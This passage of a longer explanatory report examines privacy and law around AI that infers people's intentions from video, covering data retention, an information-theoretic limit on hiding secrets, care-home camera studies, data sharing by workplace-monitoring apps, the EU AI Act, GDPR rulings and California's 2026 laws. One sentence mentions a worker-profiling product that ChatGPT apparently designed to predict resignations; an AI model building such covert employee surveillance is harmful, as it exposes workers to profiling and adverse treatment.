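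Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Life-Tags, that stores tags describing what a camera saw instead of the images. Written labels hide a person's face, body and gait, but they keep the system's conclusion, which may be the most sensitive part. They are also easier to search than video.

A label can also be wrong, and it is hard to challenge without the footage. If Amazon's van cameras had kept only the words "following too closely", a driver could not have used the video to show that another car had cut in.

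One compromise is to keep a picture only when something happens. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* (Mujirishvili, Maidhof and colleagues, 2023) reviews 22 studies, including one that put a fall detector in the homes of four older people for two months. If one of them fell, the system sent their caregiver an alert that could include a picture taken after the fall. The older people liked this because the caregiver could see that they needed help.

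Deleting video early protects people from later data breaches and from analysis by more capable future models, without making live alerts less accurate. But it can't make a manager forget what they have already read or retrieve copies that other companies hold, and it can destroy evidence that someone needs to clear their name. An employer could delete clips after a week unless a worker who appears in them asks to keep them. The same deadline should apply to labels, or the system's inferences will remain after the video is gone.

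### When the answer gives away the secret

Suppose V is the video, Z is whatever the system keeps from it, G is the intention the operator wants to know, and S is something the person wants to keep secret. A good Z is informative about G and uninformative about S. Ul Amin and colleagues describe a common way to look for one, which is to train the software to make this total as small as possible:

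error in inferring G from Z + λ × success in inferring S from Z

The number λ sets how much secrecy matters compared with usefulness. This works well when G and S have little to do with each other. For example, a filter can hide skin colour and still show that someone is falling. But if knowing G gives away S, no choice of λ will help. Information theory sets a minimum for how much Z must reveal:

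I(Z; S) ≥ I(G; S) − H(G | Z)

Here I(Z; S) is how much Z reveals about the secret S, in bits, and I(G; S) is how much the intention G reveals about it. H(G | Z) is the uncertainty about the intention that remains after seeing Z. If the intention reveals half a bit about the secret and Z leaves a tenth of a bit of uncertainty about the intention, then Z must reveal at least four-tenths of a bit about the secret. A system that always identifies the intention leaves no uncertainty, so it reveals at least as much about the secret as the intention does. Better sensors and filters can only remove what the video reveals about the secret beyond that amount.

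Suppose a care home keeps no images, only a log of what its system infers. One night the system logs "going to the toilet" seven times for one resident. Frequent trips at night can be a sign of diabetes, heart failure or a bladder problem. Assume that 10% of residents have such an illness. This figure and the ones below are invented.

| What the log shows for one night | Share of ill residents | Share of other residents | Chance that the resident is ill |
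| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one trip | 95% | 70% | 13% |
| Seven or more trips | 60% | 2% | 77% |

Knowing that she got up at least once barely changes the estimate from 10%, but the full log raises it to 77%. Blurring wouldn't help, because the log contains no pictures. Keeping no images does prevent anyone from leaking a picture of her in her nightdress, and it prevents a stranger at the software company from watching her. But anyone who reads the log could still infer that she is ill and act on it.

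A care home can reduce the privacy risk to a resident by having its video system infer less about her. If the home only wants to help her to the toilet safely, the system only needs to detect whether she is getting up now. It can alert the nurse and delete the alert once someone has answered it. The nurse may still notice that the resident has got up seven times that night, but the nurse is there to look after her, and nobody else can look up the total later.

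A doctor who wants to know whether a care home resident is getting up more often than she used to needs to know how often she gets up, which is also the evidence of illness. No technique can provide that number and hide what it suggests. The home therefore needs consent and rules on who may see the number and what they may do with it.

If an employer wants to know which employees plan to resign, the information it wants is the same information those employees need to keep private. Any system that helps the employer therefore exposes the employees to the same extent, even if it never stores any video.

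### Which filters people accept

Six of the 22 studies that Mujirishvili and colleagues reviewed used protections such as blurring, silhouettes or a closed circuit, in which video leaves the system only after an emergency or other relevant event. The protections made cameras more acceptable in all six. In one study, ten residents of a retirement community saw silhouettes of themselves doing everyday activities and had no privacy concerns. The residents saw more value in flat silhouettes than in three-dimensional figures.

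Hiding more detail can make a camera seem less useful. In another study, 25 older adults had more privacy concerns about ordinary video than about simplified images, but thought an ordinary camera would be more beneficial than one that showed them as a blob.

Six older women had cameras in their bedroom, hallway and bathroom for seven nights. The cameras recorded blurred images at hours the women had chosen. The women reported positive experiences overall, but some felt uncomfortable, and two disliked having visitors while the cameras were there. The women also preferred storing the images on a card in each camera to storing them in the cloud.

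Filters may also lead people to accept cameras where they would otherwise refuse them. In one study of older people who had fallen, 8 out of 19 would have accepted filming in the bedroom and bathroom if a filter altered the images. A camera there could save someone who falls in the shower. But a person who agrees because a silhouette looks anonymous may not realise that it still shows how often she goes to the toilet. The studies mostly asked how people felt about the images, so they are weak evidence that people would accept what AI infers from them.

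The studies also have other weaknesses. Mujirishvili and colleagues rated their quality on a 13-point scale, and only four scored as high as 10. In nine of the studies, participants answered without any direct contact with the technology. People who approved of a system also weren't always willing to use it. In the study of people who had fallen, 96% were at least partly in favour of a video system that detects falls, but only 48% said they would use it.

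### Passing the data on

A system that collects no video can still expose people if it shares the data it does collect. Northeastern University's *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examined nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. The researchers signed up as an employer, logged in as an employee and captured the data that the websites and apps sent elsewhere.

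All nine products passed on data that identified workers, such as names, email addresses and employers. The researchers counted 121 instances, 76 of which involved managers' data. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The products also sent information about online activity, such as device details and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains in total. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them.

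An Associated Press story published by ABC News described the recipients as hundreds of data brokers and technology companies. The investigation's own count suggests there were fewer, because one company, such as Google, can own several domains. Some recipients provided ordinary services such as payments, so not every transfer was a sale of data. But workers had little chance of finding out who received their data, because only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete.

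The findings concern names and online activity and don't show that any product shared camera footage. They are still relevant to inferring intentions because, as Northeastern University points out, outside companies could use records of when and how someone uses a work app to infer how committed they are to their job. These companies could therefore estimate whether an employee is likely to leave even if her office has no cameras.

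Northeastern University recommends banning the sale, sharing and unlimited retention of workers' data. A ban on sharing would also be useful in care, particularly for homes that have replaced video with written logs, because a list of every time a resident got up at night would fit in an email, while months of bedroom footage are expensive to store and awkward to send.

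## What European and British law says about inferred intentions

An employer in the European Union that wants to use software to predict from video which employees will resign must comply with two main laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any use of personal data. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems according to their use and bans some uses. One ban covers AI that infers employees' emotions, but its wording doesn't make clear whether it also covers AI that infers their intentions.

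### A missing word in the workplace ban

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The workplace ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers AI systems that "infer emotions" at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention intentions or use the term "emotion recognition system", so the wider definition doesn't automatically apply to it.

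On the narrow reading, legislators deliberately left intentions out of the ban. Recital 44, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, supports this reading because it notes that inferring "emotions or intentions" may lead to discrimination, but calls only for a ban on detecting people's "emotional state". The penalties also support it, since a large company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and courts tend not to extend rules with such heavy penalties beyond their wording.

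On the broad reading, the gap is a drafting accident. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, included intentions in its definition of emotion recognition but had no workplace ban. The European Parliament proposed the ban in 2023, perhaps without anyone checking it against the definition. The main reason for the ban, employers' power over their staff, applies to inferring intentions as well as emotions. It would also be odd to forbid software from inferring that an employee is unhappy but allow it to infer that she plans to leave.

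The European Commission adopted the broad reading in its February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It reasons that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as confirming that the ban covers intentions. But the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the ban should be interpreted. Legislators could have clarified the ban in July 2026, when they added bans on AI-generated sexual images to Article 5, but they left the workplace ban unchanged.

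The broad reading fits the purpose of the ban better, and an employer who relied on the narrow one would take a large risk. Some predictions would be illegal on either reading. For example, software that predicts a resignation because an employee looks miserable has inferred an emotion. But a video-language model may output only the prediction, and any explanation it generates for that prediction may be unreliable.

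The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises a further doubt about how the ban applies to tools that can infer emotions but mainly do something else, such as transcribing meetings. A general video-language model is one such tool. The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, so a manager who asks such a model whether an employee seems unhappy would probably break the law, even if the model's maker never intended that use.

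### Biometric data and the exceptions

The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The AI Act defines such data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data be capable of confirming who someone is. Facial expressions, posture, gait and typing rhythm all count if software analyses them. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a supermarket system that detects whether a product goes into a basket or a bag uses no biometric data if it only recognises objects.

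The ban might therefore cover software that predicts an employee's resignation from her slumped shoulders, but not software that predicts it from her cleared desk. It would also not cover the profiling product that ChatGPT designed for Hussain, which relied on signs such as emptier calendars. A video-language model can use both posture and surroundings, and it is unclear how much of the inference must come from the employee's body for the ban to apply. Replacing video with stick figures could even make the ban more likely to apply, because the software would then have only movement to analyse.

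The safety exception covers only threats to life and health. An employer can't use it to protect property from theft or fraud, so on the broad reading a warehouse may not analyse employees' movements to work out who intends to steal. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices, but not general stress monitoring or software that looks for burnout or depression. An employer who relies on either exception has to show that the system is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, and may not reuse the data. For example, the Commission would let an employer measure lack of concentration in someone operating a dangerous machine, but not use the results to judge that person's work.

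Fatigue and pain are physical states, so systems that detect them fall outside the ban and don't need an exception. The Act also excludes the mere detection of obvious movements and expressions. Software may record that a man is smiling, but the ban applies if it infers that he is happy.

| What the system infers | Narrow reading | Commission's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From posture, that an employee will resign | Legal | Illegal |
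| From a calendar, that an employee will resign | Legal | Legal |
| From movements, that an employee intends to steal | Legal | Illegal |
| From movements, that a customer is about to commit a robbery | Legal | Legal, with safeguards |
| That a driver is tired | Legal | Legal |
| That a care home resident is about to get up | Legal | Legal |

"Legal" here means only that the workplace ban doesn't apply. Other laws, including the GDPR, may still forbid the system. The Commission accepts the robbery detector only if the shop doesn't use it to track employees. It also places care robots outside the ban, even though they may pick up some emotions of nearby staff. The care home must then try to avoid analysing the staff, and must make sure that they don't suffer because of what the robot infers.

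Two other bans in the Act come close to covering intention inference. One forbids sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer characteristics such as political opinions or trade union membership, in any setting. It would cover software that infers from a man's behaviour on camera that he belongs to a union, but perhaps not software that infers he intends to join one. The other forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. The Commission thinks this doesn't normally apply to businesses protecting their own interests, so it probably wouldn't help an honest warehouse worker whom theft-detection software keeps flagging.

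### When monitoring counts as high-risk

A system that the Act doesn't ban may still be "high-risk", meaning it is legal but subject to extra duties. This category includes all emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't prohibit. The Act's definition of these systems includes inferring intentions, so the category covers systems that infer intentions from biometric data in shops and care homes. Read literally, the definition could cover a bed alarm that infers from a resident's movements that she intends to get up, unless the alarm counts as only detecting an obvious movement. People who want to use intention inference to help others can fairly object that the extra duties are excessive for a bed alarm.

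Many systems for managing workers are also high-risk, whether or not they use biometric data. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, they include tools that allocate work, assess performance, monitor behaviour or affect whether someone keeps their job. The software that predicts resignations from calendars would be high-risk if the employer used the results to decide who gets promoted.

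The maker of a listed system can avoid the high-risk label if the system does only a minor job, such as indexing documents before a person assesses them. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat predictions about someone's likely behaviour as profiling. A system that gives a manager a specific recommendation doesn't qualify either, even if the manager makes the final decision, because it does more than preparatory work.

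Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intended, and most general video-language models aren't intended for managing staff. An employer who gives one a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's legal duties. A manager who asks a model one question about last month's footage may not know that these duties could apply.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. It also has to state how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. This would help a care home that wants to know the error rate for people with dementia. An employer who uses the system has to:

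- tell workers and their representatives before starting to use it
- give the job of overseeing it to someone with the right training and authority
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

The logs could help an inspector find out what a system had inferred about workers, but the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to include every question a manager typed.

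### Dates after the 2026 changes

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and worker management | 2 December 2027 |
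| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties for such systems begin, those duties apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The company can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements. This gives employers a reason to buy early and makers a reason to avoid large updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is worded so broadly that companies might also use it to avoid telling people about an older emotion recognition system, although the GDPR would normally require them to tell people anyway.

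The guidelines on what counts as high-risk could also still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission consulted on them until July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

### What work platforms may not predict

The clearest European ban on inferring intentions is in the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million and note that apps now also organise cleaning and care work. Under Article 7, a platform may not use automated systems to:

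- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively
- infer sensitive facts such as their health, disability, migration status, political opinions or trade union membership
- process data about their emotional or psychological state
- process data about their private conversations
- collect data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work

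These rules apply whether or not the data is biometric, unlike the AI Act's workplace ban. A platform may not use video, messages or location data to predict whether a courier will join a strike. The rules also apply from the start of recruitment. They don't mention resignation, though a lawyer could argue that leaving a job is part of the right to choose an occupation, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Predicting that a worker will take the platform to court would be easier to challenge, because access to a court is clearly a fundamental right.

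The directive also entitles platform workers to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest decisions that affect working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Only four of the 27 EU countries put all this into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament was still asking the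 government for a draft law in the autumn.

A directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies, so until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin generally can't sue a platform for breaking Article 7. German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the GDPR and the AI Act still protect the courier.

### Inferences under data protection law

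The GDPR has no special rule about intentions, but an inference about an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not it is correct. An organisation therefore needs one of six legal grounds for making it. Employees can rarely consent freely, so private employers often rely on the ground of "legitimate interests". To use it, an employer must have a genuine interest and no less intrusive way to serve it, and the employees' interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. A company has an interest in knowing how many people will leave next year, but it could look at past departures or run an anonymous survey, so it would struggle to show that it needed to analyse video of named employees.

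The law gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, trade union membership and some other sensitive subjects. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests to use such data must also meet a separate condition, such as having explicit consent or needing the data to provide health or social care.

The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to facts that data reveals only indirectly. Its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and a public body to publish some of them online. The declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce their sexual orientation from it.

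Later rulings make this protection a good fit for AI inferences, which are often uncertain. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it ruled that a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer. By the same reasoning, a care home can't avoid the rules on health data by arguing that its system gave only an 84% probability that a resident was taking medicine, or that he was in fact just having a drink because he was thirsty.

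Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance on video, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply once an organisation uses footage to deduce something sensitive. They don't apply merely because such a deduction is possible, as it is with almost all footage. A recording of someone in a wheelchair, for example, isn't automatically health data. An employer could therefore record the break room lawfully but break the law by asking a model who in the recording looks ill.

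The GDPR also makes purpose limitation and data minimisation legal duties. A care home that films a corridor to detect falls can't simply reuse the footage to assess its staff, because that is a different purpose. If a sensor without a camera would detect falls equally well, the home will struggle to justify filming.

Before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, an organisation has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, describing what it plans to do, why this is necessary, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. European regulators usually expect an assessment when a plan has at least two of nine listed warning signs. Inferring intentions at work or in care would normally involve several, including systematic monitoring, scoring people, new technology, and people who can't easily object, such as employees and patients. If serious risks remain, the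 organisation has to consult the regulator before it begins. Otherwise, the assessment might never leave the organisation, because there is no general duty to publish it.

People have also gained stronger rights over automated decisions since Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" data in 2019. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. If an outside firm supplied scores predicting which employees would resign, and managers nearly always followed them, an employee could make the same argument.

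In 2025, the Court held that an Austrian woman who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. The credit company couldn't withhold it just by claiming a trade secret, and had to let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests. An employee with such an explanation might be able to show that a resignation score rested on irrelevant footage.

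### Rulings on cameras at work

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on several workplace camera cases under the right to private life. The court is separate from the EU, and Britain still accepts its jurisdiction.

In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), two mathematics professors objected to cameras in their university's lecture halls. The dean wanted the cameras to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. The Montenegrin courts thought the cameras didn't affect private life, because lecture halls are public places. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by four votes to three, saying that private life can include the relationships teachers form with students in lecture halls. The cameras were unlawful because Montenegrin law didn't allow them for monitoring teaching, and allowed them for protecting people or property only if there was no other way to do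 it, which nobody had shown.

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), by contrast, the court found no violation, by 14 votes to three. A supermarket manager noticed losses that exceeded €20,000 in one month, and installed visible cameras at the exits and hidden ones over the tills. Ten days of footage showed employees helping customers and colleagues to steal, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people. Five of them complained that nobody had told them about the hidden cameras. The court held that the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft, that the filming was short and covered an area open to the public, and that few people saw the recordings.

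The court added that the "slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing wouldn't justify hidden cameras. This is a problem for software that looks for employees who intend to steal, because it analyses everyone before the employer has reason to suspect anyone. The supermarket also caught people in the act, whereas a system that infers intentions would flag some who had done nothing. Neither ruling involved AI, but both suggest that an employer needs a specific reason to watch staff and must limit the watching to that reason.

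The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 for monitoring its staff too closely. Cameras continuously recorded sound and pictures in an area where employees worked and took breaks, and managers could watch live on their phones. The company said the cameras were meant to prevent theft. It also used software that took regular screenshots and counted employees as inactive after a few minutes without typing or moving the mouse, and the company could deduct that time from their pay. The CNIL found that no exceptional circumstances justified constant filming and that the company had not carried out an impact assessment for the software. The filming was already excessive, so using software to infer intentions from it would have made the company's position worse.

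### British rules on monitoring workers

A British employer who wants to infer intentions from video mainly has to comply with data protection law, which Britain based on the GDPR and has since changed in places. The EU's Platform Work Directive doesn't apply to employers in Britain, and the EU's AI Act applies only if they sell AI systems in the EU or use the output there. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make automated decisions, as long as people can object and ask for human review. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, so the rules for a decision can depend on whether an inference counts as sensitive. British courts can take the Court of Justice's recent rulings on this question into account but don't have to follow them.

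The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It advises employers to:

- have a clear purpose and use the least intrusive way to achieve it
- tell workers what monitoring takes place and why
- carry out an impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk
- monitor people secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime
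- remember that people working from home expect more privacy than they would in an office

The guidance isn't law in itself, but the ICO can enforce the law behind it. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company hadn't offered them a proper alternative, and the ICO said it could have used less intrusive methods, such as ID cards. If checking attendance didn't justify collecting biometric data, an employer would presumably need a much better reason to use such data to guess who will resign. The ICO also warned in 2022 that AI for analysing emotions was immature and might never work.

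Britain has no specific ban on inferring workers' intentions, so an employee challenging a system would have to argue that it was unnecessary, unfair or discriminatory. Judging each system separately is more flexible than a ban, but the employee would first have to find out that the system existed.

### Cameras in private homes

The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does purely for personal or household reasons, and British law has the same exemption. A man who films his own kitchen and asks a model what everyone was doing there usually doesn't need a legal ground under data protection law.

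The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the exemption didn't apply to a Czech man's home security camera, because the camera covered a public space. František Ryneš had put it under the eaves of his house after someone repeatedly broke his family's windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When another window was broken in October 2007, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained about being filmed. The ruling didn't necessarily make the filming illegal, since Ryneš could argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

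In a similar British case, *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford found that a man had breached data protection law. His Ring cameras and video doorbell had collected a neighbour's data, including conversations picked up from a considerable distance. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a homeowner can lose such a case.

The exemption depends on the activity and on what the camera films, so it leaves people who live in the house with little protection. A woman whose partner searches indoor footage for signs that she is planning to leave him may have no claim under data protection law. She might have a claim under laws against stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour, but those usually require more than a single search.

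A nanny's position is less clear, because the house is also her workplace. The Commission interprets "workplace" in the AI Act broadly, and this could include a family's home. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and parents would probably say this applies to them. The CNIL advises French householders to tell nannies and carers about cameras. A court might well decide that a family that employs someone falls outside the household exemption, at least when the camera is there to check on the employee.

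The exemption covers the family but not the company that sells the camera. If Google or Ring uses a family's footage for its own purposes, such as improving its software, it needs its own legal basis.

### Care homes and families

If a care home and a daughter use the same camera to work out when an elderly woman is about to get up, most of the law applies only to the care home.

| Rules | Care home | Daughter using a camera in her mother's house |
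| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection law | Applies | Usually exempt indoors |
| AI Act duties for users of AI (EU only) | Apply | Exempt if the use is purely personal |
| Human rights law | Applies to public bodies and, in Britain, to much publicly funded care | Doesn't apply to her directly |
| Care inspections | Apply in most countries | None |

The care home has to have a legal ground, meet the extra condition for health data, and tell residents, visitors and staff about the camera. It will almost certainly need an impact assessment. If the system counts as high-risk and the home provides a public service, the AI Act will also require the home to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. These duties give residents someone to complain to and documents to ask for.

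The mother has much less protection from her daughter. Under the household exemption, she can't demand a copy of the footage, and no inspector will ask whether the camera needs to be in the bedroom. If she has lost the capacity to decide, mental capacity law may be her main safeguard, and in England it requires her daughter to act in her best interests. Families need some freedom to look after one another without completing an impact assessment. That makes the exemption reasonable for a camera that raises an alarm after a fall, but it is harder to defend for a system that keeps a searchable record of what she does each day.

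The daughter's position changes if a care agency gets access to the camera. Once the agency uses the footage to plan visits or check on its staff, it has to comply with data protection law, even though the camera is in a private house and she bought it.

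## What United States law says about inferred intentions

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so employees flagged by software as likely to resign have to rely on state laws and a few narrow federal ones. California came closest to banning such predictions, but legislators removed the language about workers' intentions from two successive bills.

### How California's ban disappeared

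California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which the legislature debated in 2025, would have regulated "automated decision systems", programs that produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. The bill would have stopped employers from using them for "predictive behavior analysis". According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, this meant any system or tool that predicts or infers a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions. Government Technology reported that the term also covered personality and emotional states.

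The Assembly, California's lower house, removed the ban on predicting intentions before passing the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in October 2025. He objected that employers would have to give notice of even "the most innocuous tools", and that the bill restricted the use of such tools too broadly, for example by limiting decisions based on customer ratings. The veto doesn't show what he thought of the ban, which was no longer in the bill.

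McNerney proposed the ban again in February 2026, in SB 947. The ban's scope narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. The April wording below comes from a California Senate analysis, and the June wording from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Version of SB 947 | What employers could not use software to do |
| --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Predict, infer or modify a worker's behaviour, beliefs, intentions, personality, emotional state or other characteristics |
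| June 2026 | Predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions in order to make a decision about their job |
| Signed on 30 September 2026 | No general ban on predicting intentions |

The ban was still in the bill when the committee approved it by ten votes to four on 23 June. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates the last amendment, made on the Assembly floor, to 21 August. The amended text strikes out both the definition and the ban. The Assembly passed the bill nine days later.

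The bill's published history gives no reason for the deletion. The same amendment also removed independent contractors from the bill and replaced workers' right to a copy of their data with a right to a description of it. The deletion looks more like part of a late compromise with employers, or with a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, than a decision specifically about intentions.

### Why people wanted the ban, and why others didn't

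Sen. Jerry McNerney's office argued in February 2026 that some systems profile employees and could lead to action against them for what the AI "predicts" they will do. A coalition of unions and privacy groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the ban would protect workers from discipline for "actions they have not committed". This is the argument that people can change their minds, applied to employment law.

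The committee's analysis also shows that employers can already buy such predictions. A product called Perceptryx uses staff surveys and personnel data to predict "retention risk", and its "Union Vulnerability Index" flags groups or locations where workers might organise. It doesn't use video, so a ban limited to cameras would not have covered it.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 947 as a whole, saying that it regulated even low-risk software and that any mistake could lead to expensive lawsuits for small employers. California Farm Bureau's *Farm Bureau-Opposed Employment Technology Bills Advance* (2026) raised similar objections. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmaker Proposes "No Robo Bosses" Act* (2025) had specifically criticised the prediction ban when it was part of SB 7, warning that it could also cover common uses of AI.

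That criticism was also partly right about SB 947. The June version covered predictions of any behaviour, and the decisions it listed included work schedules and workplace safety. It might have made it illegal for a restaurant to predict which staff would be late so that it could arrange cover, or for a warehouse to use predictive brakes on its forklifts.

But this is a reason to remove "behavior" from the definition, and it applies much less to "intentions". Legislators deleted the whole ban, though they could have banned predictions about who will resign, complain or join a union without affecting the restaurant's rota.

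### What the signed laws forbid

The signed text of SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not use an automated decision system to:

- break employment, safety or civil rights laws, or prevent compliance with them
- infer a protected status, such as an employee's religion, disability or medical condition
- "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights

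The second rule could help the man with the pill if he took it in a break room instead of his kitchen. It would be illegal for software to infer from the video that he had a medical condition, even if nobody acted on the inference.

The third rule, as signed, bans predicting "and" taking action, so an employer could argue that it may predict who will complain as long as it doesn't punish them. The employer would then have a list of likely complainers, which is what supporters of a ban most fear. The committee's analysis in June described a ban on predicting "or" taking action, and SB 7 would have banned identifying, profiling or predicting as well as acting.

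SB 947 also forbids employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer has to notify the employee in writing. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a second law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI in surveillance tools, including video, to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The law doesn't mention intentions. Its definition of neural data also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a guess about someone's mind based on video doesn't count as neural data. UNESCO's Recommendation does cover non-neural data that can reveal mental states.

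The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) describes a much broader April version of the bill, which also banned inferences from a person's gait, inferences about workers engaging in legally protected activity, and most facial recognition. The bill's author, Isaac Bryan, wanted to stop employers from inferring how likely workers were to unionise or speak up about violations. Cities and counties worried that a court might read the ban on inferring protected activity as covering ordinary cameras, key fobs and chat software, which record such activity incidentally. The final version dropped all three restrictions.

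The exception for safety also changed. The April version would have let employers use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools made none of the forbidden inferences. The signed law drops that condition and states that it doesn't prohibit using a tool "to ensure safety". An employer might therefore claim that it can infer drivers' anger or anxiety to prevent crashes, which the April version would have ruled out. A court could reject that claim because accepting it would let employers avoid the main ban by calling almost anything a safety measure.

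The third law, AB 1331, is narrower still. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, describes it as a ban on any kind of AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The 2025 version of the bill would also have covered other private, off-duty areas and required employers to switch off surveillance tools when workers were off duty. California already barred employers from recording video in toilets and changing rooms without a court order, so the new law probably matters most for sensors that analyse people without recording them.

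### One worker flagged as likely to quit

A California employer's cameras might feed a system that flags an employee as likely to quit. Which of the new laws apply would depend on how the system made that prediction and what the employee's manager does next.

| What happens | Result under the new laws |
| --- | --- |
| The system flags her because she arrives late and clears her desk | No specific ban |
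| It flags her because she looks miserable | AB 1883 bans the inference |
| Her manager gives a promotion to someone else | SB 947 requires no human check or notice |
| Her manager dismisses her, relying mainly on the flag | SB 947 requires a human check and a notice |
| Her manager dismisses her because the system predicts a complaint about unpaid wages | SB 947 bans this |
| The system watches her in the bathroom | AB 1331 bans this |

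The first and third rows are the most worrying, because an employer that predicts resignations would usually use the results to decide who gets promotions, training or raises, and SB 947's human check covers only discipline and dismissal. An employee could argue that leaving a job is a legal right, so passing her over because she might leave is forbidden, but no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

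Even when the human check applies, it may not help her. Before August, the bill required an independent investigation, but the signed law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the flag. A manager could therefore watch the footage of her clearing her desk and agree that she seems to be leaving. It is also unclear what would corroborate a prediction about next spring. Colleagues might confirm that she has been unhappy, but that doesn't show she will leave.

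The notice requirement has a similar weakness, because the employer has to send a notice only if it relied primarily on the software, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. If a worker can show that the employer used an automated system to discipline her, SB 947 makes the employer prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives her an advantage in a legal case, but she first has to learn that the employer used such a system.

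The law may also not cover some uses of a video-language model, such as when a manager asks one about an employee. If the model replies that she is "likely to resign", that is probably a classification, which SB 947 covers. But if it writes a paragraph describing her last month at work, and the manager draws the same conclusion from it, the paragraph might not be a "simplified output".
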